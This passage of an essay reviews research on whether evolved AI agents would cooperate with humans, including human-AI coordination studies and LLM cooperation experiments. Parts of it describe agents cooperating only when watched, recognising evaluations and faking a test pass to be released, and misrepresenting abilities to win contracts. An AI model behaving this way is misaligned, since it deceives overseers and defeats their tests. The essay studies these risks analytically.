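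The most basic objection, from a critic who writes as TekhneMakre, is that selection favours genes that become more common relative to their rivals, whatever happens to the size of the population. If a gene gives its carriers slightly more offspring than everyone else, but each copy slightly lowers reproduction throughout the species, it spreads to every member even if the species dies out as a result. Defectors in the donation game take over in the same way while the average payoff falls to zero. On this view, the existence of eight billion people doesn't show that people want what selection favoured. Cannell responds that selection also acts on larger groups and eliminates those that selfish genes have ruined, but TekhneMakre thinks this accounts for very little of the selection that produced humans.

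The two continued the argument in a written dialogue, *Are humans misaligned with evolution?* (2023). TekhneMakre points out that few men are keen to donate sperm and that many couples who could raise children avoid having them. TekhneMakre is also revolted by the thought of a humanity made up only of copies of oneself, and imagines that others are too. Cannell mentions men who have gone to great lengths, even committing crimes, to father as many children as possible through sperm donation. TekhneMakre accepts these cases but considers them very rare.

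Soares, in *Humans aren't fitness maximizers*, imagines an offer to kill you and replace you with a being that will use your atoms to spread your genes as widely as possible. If you cared only about genetic fitness, you would gladly accept. Soares also doubts that parents would stop loving their children if the children moved to silicon and no longer had genomes. Parental love evolved because it helped genes spread, but parents love the child. A commenter on the essay notes that evolutionary psychologists have taken a similar view since the late 1980s. In their view, people carry out adaptations that respond to food, mates and kin, and do not calculate their fitness.

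Cannell largely agrees about individuals. He thinks a brain that runs on 20 watts does better by following many rough guides to fitness than by computing it. He and TekhneMakre disagree about how long such guides keep working. TekhneMakre argues that people wanted technology for its own benefits, that it happened to make them numerous, and that with more power they might abandon DNA altogether. Cannell objects that predictions about the future are not evidence. That is fair as far as the historical record goes, but some people already say they would like to leave biology behind, and their stated wishes are evidence available now.

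They also set different standards for success. Cannell counts anything well short of extinction as at least a partial success. When another reader guessed that the future would contain about 1% of what evolution could have achieved with fully obedient humans, Cannell did not regard this as failure. An AI future in which people survived with 1% of what they might have had would not be a failure by this standard either.

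### What the human case implies for bred agents

Quintin Pope, another AI researcher, denies that the human case is evidence about AI. In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, he stresses that in other species, what each generation learns is lost when it dies, and only genes pass information on. According to *A lens on the sharp left turn*, he argues that ordinary AI training is more like one continuous lifetime. This objection is much weaker for agents bred in a simulation, because they do have generations. It becomes somewhat stronger if copies inherit what their parents learned, as the policy networks did in the experiment by Wang and colleagues.

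If the human case is relevant, its implications depend on what the simulation scores:

| | Fitness ignores humans | Fitness counts human welfare |
|---|---|---|
| **Cannell is right:** evolved agents mostly keep doing what selection favoured | Agents go on multiplying and gathering resources, whatever happens to people | Most agents go on benefiting people |
| **His critics are right:** evolved agents follow drives that can part from fitness | Agents have drives suited to their old world, which might or might not include a sociability that extends to people | Agents care about things that went with human welfare in the simulation and may neglect the welfare itself |

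Parental love shows that selection for gene copies can produce sincere concern for somebody else. But that concern arose towards those who carried the parents' genes, and humans would not be related to the agents in that way. Cannell's optimism therefore supports the pessimists if the scoring leaves humans out. The critics' view is worrying for a breeder who has carefully rewarded good treatment of people, but it leaves more hope for agents that nobody bred to treat people well.

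Cannell thinks a population can be well aligned even when most of its members are not, because individual deviations cancel out. A reader of *Are humans misaligned with evolution?* asked what would happen with a single superintelligent AI that cared about human welfare as much as a randomly chosen person cares about having as many descendants as possible. In the dialogue, Cannell discusses a similar case where one medieval person takes over the world by magic. He gives a 50 to 90% chance that human genes would still do reasonably well, and concedes that this leaves a high risk of disaster. A million copies of one winning agent would be no safer than that single person, because they would all deviate in the same direction. Relying on Cannell's argument would therefore require releasing a varied population.

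### Cooperating only when it shows

Sotala and Yampolskiy doubt that competition would make AIs truly altruistic. They argue that an agent does better with "Machiavellian tit-for-tat", cultivating a reputation for cooperation when that benefits it and acting selfishly when it can get away with it. They add that humans seem strongly disposed to behave this way.

Whether cheating only when detection is unlikely beats honest cooperation depends on how well an agent can judge the risk of being caught. Suppose two agents playing the donation game meet ten times on average, and a partner that detects a refusal to help never helps again. Refusing saves an agent 1, but if its partner finds out, the agent loses an average of nine further meetings worth 2 each, or 18 in total. Cheating is worthwhile only when the chance of detection is below 1 in 18, or about 5.6%. An agent that cannot reliably recognise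 when the risk is that low does better by always helping, and a sincere liking for its partner would keep it from being tempted to cheat. An agent that recognises these opportunities perfectly gains 1 from each.

Greater intelligence could favor either cooperative values or merely strategic cooperation, since it helps agents to deceive their partners and also helps partners to detect deception. But the agents would have learned to deceive observers much sharper than humans, so they might seem sincere to us even if they rarely fooled each other.

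Feigned cooperation still benefits people while it lasts, and they could live with strategic cooperators for as long as they could detect and punish bad behaviour. J. Storrs Hall, who looks for traits such as honesty that survive competition, also wants AIs to be self-interested. Sotala and Yampolskiy report that he wants this because a creature with no interests of its own is hard to punish.

### Testing for altruism inside a simulation

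Researchers can distinguish a value from a strategy only by putting an agent in a situation where it believes cooperation won't benefit it. The final test in Cannell's *Learning Other's Values or Empowerment in simulation sandboxes is all you need* is an extreme case, because the winning agent must choose between permanent power and dying to revive the others. Nobody can reward a dead agent, so one that has cooperated only for its own advantage should choose power.

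Cannell compares the losers' choice among the winners' worlds to the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism, a method from auction theory that measures how much one participant's choice benefits or harms everyone else. The losers' choice is a useful addition to the verdict of judges, who may admire a noble gesture, because the losers have to consider what their lives would be like afterwards.

An agent could still pass the test for the wrong reasons, such as wanting glory or expecting an afterlife. The parochial altruists in Choi and Bowles's simulation, which risk death for their own group and attack others, could pass easily if the dead were their comrades. The test would be more relevant to humans if the list of the dead contained only strangers, preferably weak ones of a different kind that had never been useful to the winner.

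False passes matter most when true altruism is rare. Suppose 1% of agent designs produce altruists, which always pass, and 1% of the other designs pass for some unrelated reason. About half the designs that pass will then not produce altruists. If researchers keep breeding from designs that pass, the sacrifice also helps a design leave more copies. Selection could then produce agents that give up their lives whenever a story ends with magical powers but behave quite differently in an office. Researchers should therefore run some tests that don't affect which designs they copy.

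The test also depends on the agent taking its world to be real. Cannell thinks his agents would probably lack the concepts needed to imagine a simulation. That may be true of agents that grow up in a closed world, but recent language models sometimes recognise when they are being evaluated, according to research cited in *The Possibility of Artificial Intelligence Becoming a Subject and the Alignment Problem* (Mossakowski and Grass, 2026). An agent that suspected it was being tested could choose to die in the simulation in the hope that its makers would release it.

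Even an agent that passes sincerely may understand its principles differently from us. Sotala and Yampolskiy repeat an example from Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom in which an AI accepts that painlessly killing somebody who will die in a microsecond anyway is no crime if it achieves some other good. Humans would find this principle fairly harmless until the AI redefined a millennium as a second. A test would expose the problem only if its designers had thought to vary how the agent measures time.

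Researchers can sometimes examine an agent's motives without relying on its behaviour. Wang and colleagues read the numbers in their reward networks and found that the Cleanup agents were rewarded for others' success. A reward function with millions of numbers would be much harder to interpret, and even researchers who understand the reward can't be sure what the agent has come to want. As a commenter on *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* notes, training an agent with a certain reward doesn't guarantee that it will explicitly desire that reward. An agent that is rewarded whenever others eat may learn to care about them, or it may only learn to value cleaning water.

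## Whether agents trained only with each other can work with people

An agent whose goal is to help people can still be a bad partner if it can't work out what they are trying to do. Researchers have tested this skill by training agents only with other agents and then pairing them with humans, or with programs that imitate humans. Most of these tests use games in which all players receive the same reward, so an agent can't gain at its partner's expense. Melting Pot also tests agents with unfamiliar partners, but those partners are artificial agents with no human habits.

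### Overcooked

Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, built a simplified version of the video game Overcooked in which two cooks share a small kitchen. They put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps for the soup to cook, put it in a dish and serve it. Each soup earns both players 20 points. At every step a cook can move in one of four directions, stand still or use whatever it is facing. The five kitchens pose different difficulties. In one the cooks easily collide, and in another neither can serve a soup without the other's help.

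Some agents learned by self-play, and others learned in a population of three. In the population, the software kept replacing the worst performer with a copy of the best and randomly changing the copy's training settings. This is close to co-evolution, although the random changes affected how the agents learned rather than what they had already learned. For comparison, the researchers trained another agent with a model of human play. The model was a neural network trained to imitate half of the games they had recorded between people, which numbered 12 to 17 in each kitchen.

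The self-play and population agents scored very well with agents of their own type but much worse with a second imitation of human play, made from the other half of the recordings. The researchers then recruited 60 people, each of whom played in all five kitchens with one type of agent. The agent that had trained with the human model did better than the other two types in three kitchens and about as well as the better of them in the remaining two. Its overall lead was statistically significant but smaller than in simulation. The researchers had left out games in which people, apparently curious how the agent would react, mostly got in its way. With those games included, the lead over self-play fell just short of significance.

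The agents' mistakes help explain the scores. In a kitchen with two pots, self-play agents used only the top one. People used both, so an agent might wait for soup from the top pot while its partner filled the bottom one. In a ring-shaped kitchen, the cooks block each other unless they go round in the same direction. The self-play and population agents usually expected one particular direction, and if a person went the other way, the two kept colliding until the person changed direction.

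In the most cramped kitchen, people worked out which route an agent kept taking and stayed clear of it. The imitations of human play could not learn this way, which may be why the agents did worse with them than with real people.

### Conventions that humans do not share

Going round the ring clockwise is exactly as good as going anticlockwise, provided both cooks do the same. A convention is a rule like this, which works because others follow it too. Suppose agents meet in a corridor and get 1 point if both keep to their right or both keep to their left, and nothing otherwise. If a share x of the population keeps right, an agent that keeps right averages x and one that keeps left averages 1 − x. The replicator equation then gives

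dx/dt = x(1 − x)(2x − 1)

The right-hand side is positive when x is above one half and negative when it is below. A large population that starts with 51% of agents keeping right will end up with nearly all keeping right, and one that starts with 49% will end up keeping left. The random starting weights may decide which happens. Both populations reach the highest possible score, but an agent from one will collide with every agent from the other.

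A complicated task involves many such choices. If it has ten, each with two equally good options, and two populations settle them at random, the chance that they agree on all ten is 1 in 1,024. Selection for very high fitness doesn't help, because it makes members of a population more like each other but no more like outsiders. It may do harm, since agents that meet only one convention gain nothing by staying flexible. Carroll and colleagues saw their self-play agents become very specialised during training.

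The problem is severe in Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and can give only a few kinds of hint. *The Hanabi Challenge* (2019) reports that agents from separate training runs scored only slightly above zero when they played together. Carroll and colleagues mention Hanabi agents that learned to use the hint "red" or "yellow" to mean that a player's newest card was safe to play, which no human would immediately understand.

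### Varied partners

In *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (2021), Strouse, McKee and colleagues at DeepMind produced better partners for people without using any human play in training. In their method, called Fictitious Co-Play, they first trained 32 agents separately by self-play, each from different random starting weights. They kept three versions of each agent: untrained, at half its final score, and fully trained. These 96 partners differed in their conventions and skill. A new agent then practised with all of them while they learned nothing further, so it had to do all the adapting.

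The test used a version of Overcooked with tomatoes instead of onions. The table shows the average number of soups agents delivered per game with two kinds of unfamiliar partner.

| Practice partners | With an imitation of human play | With an untrained agent |
|---|---|---|
| 32 agents, all three versions of each | 10.6 | 8.6 |
| 32 agents, finished versions only | 4.7 | 1.0 |
| 32 agents with varied networks, finished versions only | 7.0 | 3.2 |

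Practising with unskilled partners made the greatest difference. The number of agents mattered less. Training with all three versions of just four agents still led to a score of 8.4 when paired with the imitation of human play, compared with 10.8 for training with 128 agents.

In the main study, 114 people played 20 one-minute games each. They delivered the most soups with Fictitious Co-Play agents and preferred them to every alternative, including an agent that had trained with a model of human play. They did significantly worse with agents from a population that was as large as Fictitious Co-Play's, at 32 agents, but had learned together in random pairs. Strouse and colleagues explain that learning together encourages agents to play the same way, which is consistent with the corridor example.

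A large co-evolving population may therefore contain little of the variety that prepares agents for people. Designers could add variety by keeping several populations apart and letting agents practise with members of all of them. They could also keep early agents as practice partners. In an ordinary run, these clumsy agents disappear before skilled ones evolve, so the skilled agents may never learn to cope with a slow or confused partner.

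### Diplomacy

In the board game Diplomacy, players have to cooperate even though their interests conflict. Seven players compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe, and a player who controls 18 wins. All players reveal their orders at the same time. One player's unit can support another player's attack, but only if the support order exactly matches the attack order. In the "no-press" version, players can't talk, so they have to form alliances through their moves.

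In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (2021), Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues at Facebook trained an agent called DORA by self-play, without human data. In a two-player version of the game, DORA beat top human players, averaging 87% of the available score over 26 games, or 78% after a correction for luck. In the seven-player game, a single DORA playing with six copies of SearchBot, an agent built from human games, averaged 11%, below the 14.3% that equally good players would average.

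A single SearchBot among six DORAs averaged just 1.1%, so DORA was not simply a weak player. Each agent did badly among players that followed different conventions. Even two DORAs from separate training runs were incompatible. One averaged 7.5% among six copies of the other, which averaged 3.2% when the roles were reversed.

Two-player games are easier for self-play when one side's gain is the other's loss. An agent that has prepared for the best possible opponent does at least as well when a human makes a mistake, so it doesn't need to share human conventions. In a cooperative task, the same mistake can ruin the agent's plan because the plan depends on the human's help.

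A year later, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, largely solved this problem by using human data. They trained a neural network to imitate human games, and then penalised the players in their simulations for departing from its predictions. A player's adjusted payoff was

U = u − λ Σ π(a) log(π(a)/τ(a))

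Here u is the player's expected score, π(a) is the probability that it chooses action a, τ(a) is the probability that the imitation network gives that action, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. If a player is certain to choose one action, the penalty is 0.69λ when the network predicts that people choose it half the time, and 4.6λ when it predicts that they choose it once in 100 times.

Simulated players with a high λ followed human habits closely, while those with a low λ mainly tried to score. The finished agent, Diplodocus, modelled the people it played with as a similar mixture but used a low λ for its own moves, so it could anticipate human behaviour without copying human mistakes.

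The researchers tested two versions of Diplodocus in a tournament of 200 games with 62 people. Each game had one agent and six humans, who did not know which player was the agent.

| Agent | Average score |
|---|---|
| Diplodocus, two versions | 27% and 26% |
| Agent trained to respond to the imitation network | 23% |
| DORA | 13% |

One version of Diplodocus ranked first among the 43 players with at least five games, and DORA ranked 32nd. The margins of error are too wide to conclude that Diplodocus is better than the best humans, but its lead over DORA is large.

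The researchers also trained an agent that began with the imitation network and then learned by unrestricted self-play, but its moves became less human as training went on. In games against a mixture of other agents, it scored 15% on average, close to DORA's 13% and far below the 28 to 29% of the two Diplodocus versions.

### How far the gap has closed

Carroll and colleagues trained separate agents for each kitchen. They suggested that self-play might work better if one agent had to handle many kitchens, because it would need more general ways of coordinating. Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025) tried this with a wide range of computer-generated kitchens in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*. Their agents learned only by self-play but cooperated successfully with people. The researchers believe this challenges the prevailing view that self-play is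 insufficient.

In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026), Zhang, Liang and colleagues trained an agent in varied kitchens with varied partners. The agent also had to predict what would happen next in the kitchen, which depends partly on what its partner does. In a study with 73 people and two kitchens, it scored higher than agents trained by five other methods, and people rated it the most adaptable. It had never trained in those two kitchens, whereas the agents from four of the other methods had been trained specifically for them.

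This agent learned to judge its partner's skill. In one situation, it put its onion in the nearest pot when its partner was skilled, relying on the partner to add another. With a less skilled partner, it usually put the onion in a pot that needed only one more, so that at least one soup would start cooking.

Zhang and colleagues also found that varied surroundings alone didn't fully prepare agents for new partners. In a simpler task, two agents had to reach the same one of two goals. When both the partner and the goal locations were new, agents trained by self-play across many layouts scored about half as much as agents that had also practised with varied partners. The self-play agents could handle new locations, but they had learned conventions that their new partners didn't share.

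The best agents may already be as good as human partners in some kitchens. In *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (Sarkar, Shih and Sadigh, 2023), people in the ring-shaped kitchen scored higher with one type of agent than with an expert human, with whom they averaged 3.25. In a study by Zhang and colleagues that included the same kitchen, their agent outscored agents trained with the method Sarkar's team had used for that type. However, *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026) tested 40 people in five kitchens and found that human-agent teams generally scored lower than teams of two agents. The paper attributes this to differences in people's experience with the game.

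A high team score can also come from an agent's speed. *Modeling Latent Partner Strategies for Adaptive Zero-Shot Human-Agent Collaboration* (2025) removed this advantage by slowing its agents to the pace of an average human player. In a study with data from 119 people, an agent that inferred its partner's strategy still led to higher team scores than two earlier methods. People may also adapt to the agent. In an Overcooked study in *CoGrid & the Multi-User Gymnasium* (2026), people playing with an AI tended to take over serving the dishes and leave the onions to their partner, with no visible effect on the score.

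Progress in Hanabi has relied more on human data. *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (2022) reports that two agents trained with such data were better than human experts at playing with a wide range of strangers. The experts, each with more than 500 hours of play, still seemed to do better with one another, though the number of games was small. In *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (2025), Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues call seamless coordination with humans a significant open challenge.

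Agents trained without human data can therefore work well with people in small simulated kitchens where everyone has the same goal of serving soup. Agents co-evolved in a rich world would have many more conventions, perhaps including a language. Bakhtin and colleagues (2022) note that agents that learned to communicate freely by self-play would almost certainly not speak English.

### Misunderstanding people and not caring about them

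In Overcooked, an agent that blocks a person's way loses points too. It fails because it follows different conventions from the person's, so its failure is no evidence of whether it cares what happens to people, and its success is only weak evidence. Strouse and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't guarantee that an agent's behaviour will fit its partners' preferences, intentions or welfare.

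Diplodocus shows that people may like working with an agent that is not trying to benefit them. Three expert players evaluated the agents' tournament play without knowing which agent was which, and all three chose a version of Diplodocus as the agent they would most like to cooperate with. But its training rewarded only its own score, in a game where any gain for one player is a loss for the others.

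A well-meaning agent can still treat people badly if it misunderstands what they want. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a kitchen with onions and tomatoes, in which tomato soup takes many extra moves. A person who dislikes onions might reasonably make tomato soup anyway. An agent trained by Fictitious Co-Play spoiled this plan because its practice partners, though they differed in convention and skill, had all learned to maximise the score and therefore made onion soup. The paper recommends adding training partners with other preferences. An agent that had evolved to care about its partners' success could make the same mistake if it had only met partners who wanted a high score.

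Poor coordination could also weaken an agent's reasons to cooperate. Suppose an agent and a human repeatedly play the donation game, but they share so few conventions that only a fraction m of the human's help is of any use to the agent. Each act of help is then worth mb to the agent instead of b, and the condition for reciprocity becomes

δ ≥ c/(mb)

With b = 3 and c = 1, the threshold for δ is 0.33 if all the help is useful and 0.67 if half of it is. If a third or less is useful, the agent has no reason to cooperate, however likely the two are to meet again. People might also fail to notice an agent's attempts to influence them, which could make them look unresponsive. The agents trained by Weis and colleagues mostly defected against partners they had identified as unresponsive.

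This problem should shrink as agents and people get used to each other, since both benefit from learning the other's conventions. But an agent competing with people could estimate their skill, as Zhang and colleagues' agent did, and use that estimate to choose whom to cheat.

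## What changes when the agents start from human text

The robots that shared food and the agents that fought over apples started from random weights, so any regard for others had to come from their simulated worlds. Large language models have already learned a lot about humans, and some habits of cooperation, from human writing, which is full of promises, debts, gossip and quarrels about fairness. Selection doesn't have to create these habits, though it can strengthen or remove them.

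How long an inherited disposition lasts depends partly on whether it helps agents leave more copies of themselves. Suppose 99% of the agents in a population help humans, get nothing in return and leave 1% fewer copies per generation than the rest. The helpers lose their majority after about 457 generations. In that case, starting from human text delays the outcome that pessimists expect but doesn't prevent it.

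Among the agents themselves, reciprocators can do better than defectors once they make up a large enough share of the population. A population of agents with random weights would rarely start with enough reciprocators, but one that had learned from human text might, and selection would then preserve its cooperation.

### Dispositions that come with the model

*How large language models judge and influence human cooperation* (2025) tested how language models assign reputations to donors in the donation game. Most model families have been moving away from image scoring, which rates a donor only by whether it gave, towards a norm that supports more cooperation. But nearly all the models also judged donors by the gender and cultural background their names suggested. Agents evolved from such models could therefore start with human prejudices as well as human norms.

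The inherited dispositions also vary widely. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) tested 25 models from seven developers in 38 games. Cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% for OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Over four generations of OpenAI models, the rate fell from 50.3% to 1.5%, while Google's rose from 8.3% to 56.8%. All these developers train their models on human text, so much of the difference must come from what they do afterwards.

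Some of the games had a known last round, in which nobody could punish a refusal to cooperate. Anthropic's leading models still cooperated 57% of the time in that round. The newest Google models cooperated until the last round, then always defected. They seem to have cooperated as a strategy. Cooperation in the last round could reflect a cooperative value, or just a habit that the model didn't adjust to the rules.

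### Ten generations of donors

In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, Vallinder and Hughes (2024) tested how selection affects these dispositions. Twelve agents, all running on the same language model, each received 10 units of a resource and played 12 rounds of a donation game. In each round, the donor chose how much to give up and the recipient got twice that amount. No two agents met twice, so they could not return favours directly. The donor saw the share of resources the recipient had last given away, the share the recipient's partner in that exchange had given before that, and so on for up to three steps.

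Before playing, each agent wrote itself a one-sentence strategy. The agents knew that the best-performing half would survive to the next generation. The six richest agents survived, and six new agents read the survivors' strategies and wrote their own versions. Vallinder and Hughes ran this ten-generation simulation five times with each of three models.

Only the populations running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet became more cooperative on average. Donations by GPT-4o agents declined in all five runs, and several runs with Gemini 1.5 Flash improved for a while and then collapsed. Between the first and tenth generations, the typical opening donation fell from 20% to 6% among GPT-4o agents and rose from 40% to 62% among Claude agents. By the tenth generation, a typical Claude agent also followed a long list of conditions, including giving less to anyone who had recently given less than 24%.

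Even Claude's populations succeeded in only three runs out of five. The first generation gave away an average of 50, 53 and 54% of its resources in the three successful runs, and 44 and 47% in the two failures. Vallinder and Hughes suspect that a population that starts below some threshold will end in mutual defection, as the theory of reciprocity predicts. Five runs are too few to establish that such a threshold exists or where it lies.

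In another version, donors could punish recipients by spending some of their own resources to destroy twice as much of the recipient's. This appeared to help the Claude agents, which punished in only 0.06% of encounters. Gemini agents punished in 14% and ended up much poorer. Punishment helps people sustain cooperation, but it can backfire among agents that have learned about it from human text and use it badly.

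Selection may not have caused Claude's improvement. In most evolutionary simulations, copying errors are random. Here a language model wrote each new strategy, and Vallinder and Hughes noticed that new Claude agents were often more generous than the survivors they learned from, while new GPT-4o agents were often less generous. The Claude population could therefore have become more generous, and the GPT-4o population less generous, even if the survivors had been chosen at random.

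### Separating selection from rewriting

Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, added the missing comparison. Their agents did arithmetic instead of making donations. Each population contained 20 copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6 that differed only in their system prompts, the standing instructions a model reads before each task. When an agent ran out of money, the model replaced it by writing a variation on the prompt of one of the five most profitable agents. The agents had no memory and never learned how the market paid them, so they couldn't plan to exploit it.

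One market fined agents for wrong answers. Another charged them for every token, the unit of text a model produces, but not for wrong answers. A third population had no market and lost two random agents per round. The table shows averages over ten runs of 25 rounds.

| | Correct answers, first round | Correct answers, last round | Tokens per answer, last round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fines for mistakes | 37% | 94% | 443 |
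| Charges for tokens | 37% | 10% | 160 |
| Random removal | 38% | 67% | 383 |

The rise under random removal was not statistically significant, but it suggests that the model tended to write more careful prompts even when nothing rewarded them. In the market that charged for tokens, selection overcame any such tendency. Writing out the steps of a calculation uses tokens, so prompts that discouraged it spread. Accuracy then fell sharply, because answers are more likely to be right when the steps are written out.

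Anyone relying on these agents would have received nine wrong answers out of ten, even though the underlying model's abilities had not changed. This is a small version of what pessimists fear, since selection removed a useful behaviour that was not rewarded. But accuracy was a disadvantage only because it required extra tokens.

Competition can also make agents dishonest when they rewrite their own prompts. Pilgrim and colleagues describe an experiment by Ying and others (2026) in which agents bid for contracts and revised their own prompts. The agents began to misrepresent their abilities, which won them more contracts.

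### Newer models and larger groups

Later work on cooperation has mostly used other games. *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate* (2025) asked language models to write complete strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, turned the strategies into programs, and let aggressive, cooperative and neutral types compete. The more successful types left more copies until one took over. Cooperation generally did well, but aggressive strategies improved when the models criticised and revised their own work, while cooperative and neutral ones changed little.

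*Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (Zúñiga Bolívar, 2026) repeated this with four newer models and three prompt styles. When each population of 12 started with four agents of each type, cooperative agents took over more often than any other type in 10 of the 12 combinations of model and prompt style. Neutral agents narrowly led in the other two, and they also cooperated with each other most of the time. Aggressive agents took over in 2% to 27% of runs, less than the 33% expected by chance.

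The advantage largely disappeared in a harsher test, in which eight of the 12 agents started out aggressive and each move had a 10% chance of being reversed. Aggressive agents won 52 to 77% of runs, depending on the model and prompt, compared with the 67% expected by chance. A population that starts out cooperative may stay that way, but a few cooperative agents can't be relied on to change a mostly aggressive population built on the same model.

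The ranking of developers isn't stable either. GPT-4o did worst in the donation game, while its successor GPT-5.4 Mini was the most cooperative of the four models in Zúñiga Bolívar's tests. These models were also told to write strategies of a given type, so the results are better evidence of which strategies win than of what the models would choose.

Cooperation also depends on group size. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) simulated 512 users who each chose a model and a selfish or collective attitude for their agent, and who copied the choices of users who were doing better. With larger groups, the populations ended up mostly selfish and poor. In one of the games, each contribution doubles and the whole group shares it equally, so a contributor gets back half of what it puts in when the group has 4 members but about 3% when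 it has 64. The agents also saw only how many others had cooperated in the last round, so they could not refuse help to a particular free rider.

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) had six models play four social dilemmas and instructed each to maximise its own points. Without supporting rules, the five newer models nearly always defected. The oldest, GPT-4o, still cooperated about half the time in most of the games, but simulated selection replaced it with better-scoring models, and its inherited tendency to cooperate was lost. Better rules can reverse this loss of cooperation.

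The researchers then let the models play repeatedly with the same partner, hand their decisions to a mediator whose plan everyone could see, or agree on payments that depended on what each player did. In the table, 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates.

| Rules | Equal numbers of all six models | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| No supporting rules | 0.07 | 0.02 |
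| Repeated play | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Mediator | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Reputation worked much less well. Models reached only 0.32 when they could see a stranger's record, and 0.23 when they could also see the records of the stranger's earlier partners. The models usually justified cooperating by their own interests, so their cooperation was strategic. People could benefit from the same rules only if they were parties to the repeated dealings or contracts and had something to offer.

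### Moral types among hunter-gatherers

Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *An LLM-based Agent Simulation Approach to Study Moral Evolution*, gave language-model agents more ways to help or harm each other. In a simulated prehistoric society, the agents gathered plants, hunted, talked, shared food, robbed, fought and had children. A prompt gave each agent one of four moral types. Universal agents helped everyone and harmed nobody, even when others exploited them. Reciprocal agents helped those who did the same, kin-focused agents cared only about their relatives, and selfish agents only about themselves. Children always inherited their parents' type.

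Each run started with two agents of each type. The table shows how many runs each type survived for 80 steps in the four settings.

| Setting | Runs | Universal | Reciprocal | Kin-focused | Selfish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plentiful food, types visible | 8 | 4 | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| Scarce food | 4 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Less opportunity to talk | 4 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Types hidden | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

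Zhou and colleagues conclude that selfishness does badly and that universal and reciprocal morality are the most stable. Universal agents survived in 12 of the 20 runs and selfish agents in 4. But when food was plentiful, reciprocal agents survived no more often than selfish ones. Kin-focused agents did best in that setting because they joined group hunts and used what they gained for their families. Most settings had four runs, so one different outcome could change the ranking.

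Selfish agents seem to have done badly because, when food was scarce, they saw each other as competitors and attacked each other first. Universal agents had an advantage when types were hidden because they didn't need to work out whom to help. They never did anything that others could mistake for hostility, so they quickly gained a good reputation. Reciprocal agents sometimes misjudged a cooperator and lost a useful partner.

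This is the most encouraging result for people who hope broad kindness can survive competition. A universal agent would be more likely to help a human than one that favours its own group. But the agents it helped belonged to the population and could hunt with it later, whereas humans might have nothing to offer. The types also came from prompts and never mutated, so the experiment could not show whether agents would gradually become less kind. The language model may also have imitated selfish people from human stories, including quarrels that a colder and more capable selfish agent would avoid.

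### Changing the weights

These experiments selected strategies, prompts or already trained models, and none of them changed a model's weights. An evolved prompt can suppress a disposition, but the disposition stays in the weights and may return if someone replaces the prompt. Training that changes the weights can remove the disposition or create one that survives a hostile prompt.

In *You Only Align Once*, Hsing, Zheng and colleagues (2026) changed the weights of a single agent to see whether it would influence others. In their game, two teams of five choose whether to cooperate over ten rounds. Each team gains 3 points if both cooperate and loses 3 if both defect. If only one defects, it gains 6 and the other loses 6. Three rounds count for 3, 5 or 10 times as much, which makes betrayal more tempting. Team members argue in turn, then decide by majority vote.

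The researchers used a larger model to generate cooperative arguments and trained a smaller one, Qwen3-14B, to imitate them. When one trained agent joined four untrained copies of the same model, the team's cooperation rate rose from 24.8% to 62.2% in scenarios not used in training. A team of five trained agents cooperated 95.6% of the time. Training on general reasoning problems had little effect, so the content of the arguments mattered.

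The single agent worked by persuasion. When it could announce its vote but not argue for it, cooperation fell to 38%. Its influence also varied by story. In five-run tests, one trained agent raised cooperation from 38% to 80% in a story about sharing computer chips, but only from 32% to 36% in one about a trade war.

Hsing and colleagues then moved the trained model, without further training, to a world where agents need both sugar and spice and must trade to survive, but can break their promises to trading partners. One population had 100 trained agents and the other had 100 untrained agents, and all 200 received prompts telling them to exploit others. The trained agents completed 91.5% of their trades and the untrained agents 21.6%, so the trained disposition carried over to the new world despite the contrary prompt.

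This transfer test does not show that one agent can reform a population, because every agent in the better population was trained. A separate test mixed trained altruists with neutral agents. Neutral agents completed 34.8% of trades with each other when there were no altruists and 38.2% when altruists made up half the population. Smaller shares of altruists did not help. Altruists could speak to only one partner at a time in this world, whereas everyone heard their arguments in the team game.

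Persuasion can also spread defection. Hsing and colleagues trained another agent to argue for defecting, and it reduced cooperation in a team of Llama agents from 62% to 13%. In the donation game, a mutant defector's behaviour becomes common only if it leaves more descendants, whereas among agents that talk, a disposition can spread within a single conversation. This could help a breeder or undo the breeder's work. The study produced both dispositions by imitation, so it doesn't show which one selection would favour.

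#### Self-play with language models

Developers also change the weights of language models by self-play, and Cai and colleagues describe several methods. In one type, two versions of a model answer the same request, and a program predicts which answer people would prefer. Training makes the model more likely to win this comparison and penalises it for moving too far from its starting behaviour. The goal is a model that no rival can beat more than half the time. In another type, an attacking model searches for prompts that produce harmful answers while a defending model is trained to resist them, so each becomes a harder test for the other.

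Human judgement affects the score in these methods, unlike in a contest over virtual food. This makes the training more like domestication, with the usual weakness that it can reward only what the judges notice. A model that learns to please people may not have learned to help them when helping puts it at a disadvantage.

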